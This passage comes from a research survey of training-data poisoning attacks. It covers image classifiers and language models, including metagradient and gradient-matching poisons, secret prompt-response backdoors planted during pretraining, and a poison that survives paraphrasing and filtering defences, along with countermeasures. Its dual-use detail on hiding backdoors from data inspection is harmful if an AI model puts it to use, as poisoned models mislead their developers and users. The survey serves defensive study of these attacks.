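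The metagradient attack avoids overfitting to one run because each step trains a new network, with new starting parameters and a newly shuffled dataset, before updating the poison. The derivative is exact for each run, and over many steps the poison has to work for all the runs.

Engstrom and colleagues computed the poison on a metasmooth training recipe, one modified so that its derivatives are useful. A real victim would have no reason to use such a recipe, so they also trained on the poisoned images with a standard one. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the poison's effect on the metasmooth recipe.

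The attack could change both images and labels, and the altered images did not have to resemble the originals. A person inspecting the data might therefore spot these poisons much more easily than those from MetaPoison or gradient matching.

### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge assumed in the main tests | Changes to the victim's training that researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
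| Back-gradient | Lower accuracy, or confuse two classes | Training data and learning algorithm | Other learning algorithms |
| MetaPoison | One chosen error | Training data, architecture and training settings | Seed, training settings, architecture, a commercial service |
| Gradient matching | One chosen error | Architecture and the images to be altered | Seed, architecture, a commercial service |
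| Metagradients | Lower accuracy | Training data and learning algorithm | Seed, a standard recipe |

The three attacks that worked on deep networks still worked when the seed changed, but a change of architecture can matter much more. MetaPoison's images made with ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other networks, but images made with VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet-20. In a separate benchmark with smaller alterations, gradient-matching poisons made with ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on the same architecture, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Computing the poisons with a mixture of all three architectures raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

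An attack's success can also depend on routine details of training, such as the random cropping and flipping that many developers apply to images. In one test, these changes cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate recovered to 91% when the attacker's calculation included the same kind of random changes.

Both groups also tested their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its architecture and training settings. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 altered. Gradient matching on ImageNet caused the chosen error in one of five models. An attacker who knows little about the victim's setup can therefore succeed, but not reliably.

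The main limit on the metagradient attack is compute. At the speed MAGIC reached on CIFAR-10, 100 steps of the attack would take about a day. To attack a large pretraining run, the attacker would have to repeat something like the victim's training at every step, or hope that a poison computed on a much smaller model also works on the large one.

### Tests on language models

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only change a word by replacing it with another. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) got around this by optimizing probabilities over tokens and then sampling text from them. They used gradient matching to teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. They intended the method to protect dataset owners, who could use the secret to check whether somebody had trained on their data.

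They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from new starting parameters. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to make the secret detectable, with a p-value of about $10^{-55}$ for the largest model. This is very strong evidence that the model trained on the poisoned data, but the poison gave less control over the model's responses than the p-value suggests. The test counts a response token as correct if it is among the model's most likely predictions, even if it isn't the most likely one, and a random token has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in the top ten.

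To test transfer, Bouaziz and colleagues attacked a 135M model with poisons made on models of three sizes, using four secrets with one-token responses. For poisons from the 135M, 360M and 1.4B models, the p-values were about $8\times10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-11}$. These are the values we would get if the right token reached the top ten for one, two and three of the four secrets. Poisons from larger models may work better, but four secrets are too few to be sure. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

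*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* comes closer to the exact attack on images. It uses metagradients to reward a text generator for rewriting Wikipedia articles in ways that change a model as intended. After GPT-2 trained on the rewritten articles, the changes in part of its output layer formed a QR code. For a simpler 42-pixel picture, metagradients through 96 Adam updates produced a perfect copy, but those through one or eight updates did not. Metagradients computed for SGD failed even when the final training used Adam. The experiment was not an attack, and the generator had access to the target model, but it shows that training text can produce a precise change that can't be guessed from the text's subject matter.

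Many attacks on language models need no derivatives. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues in which surprisingly few documents were enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the model or dataset. The documents still have to get through the developer's filtering. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes experiments in which the effect of poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data lasted through later alignment training. Even in the tests by Bouaziz and colleagues, inserting the secret directly worked better than gradient matching. The main advantage of computing a poison is that the unwanted behaviour need not appear in the data, so searching the data for it finds nothing.

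These simpler attacks also raise the question of how much the attacker knows about the victim's training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many papers assume the attacker knows the training procedure.

### Defences before, during and after training

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when the developer applies them. Before training, a developer can filter the data. The poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* was mostly gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned sample as low quality. Filters did barely better than guessing against gradient matching on images, because the network represented the poisoned images much like clean ones. Engstrom and colleagues report no filtering test for their attack.

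A newer attack on language models makes filtering look less dependable for text as well. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every sample. The attack does not rely on derivatives through training. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting how much of a dataset comes from any one source, which reduces an attacker's share even if nobody recognizes the poison.

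Differential privacy limits the effect of any single example by adding noise to the gradients during training. Geiping and colleagues found that it could reduce their attack's success rate to below 15%, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept.

Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the model itself after training. Attribution could help by tracing a suspicious output back to the training examples that contributed to it. But attribution needs a query, and the victim of a targeted attack doesn't know which input the attacker chose.
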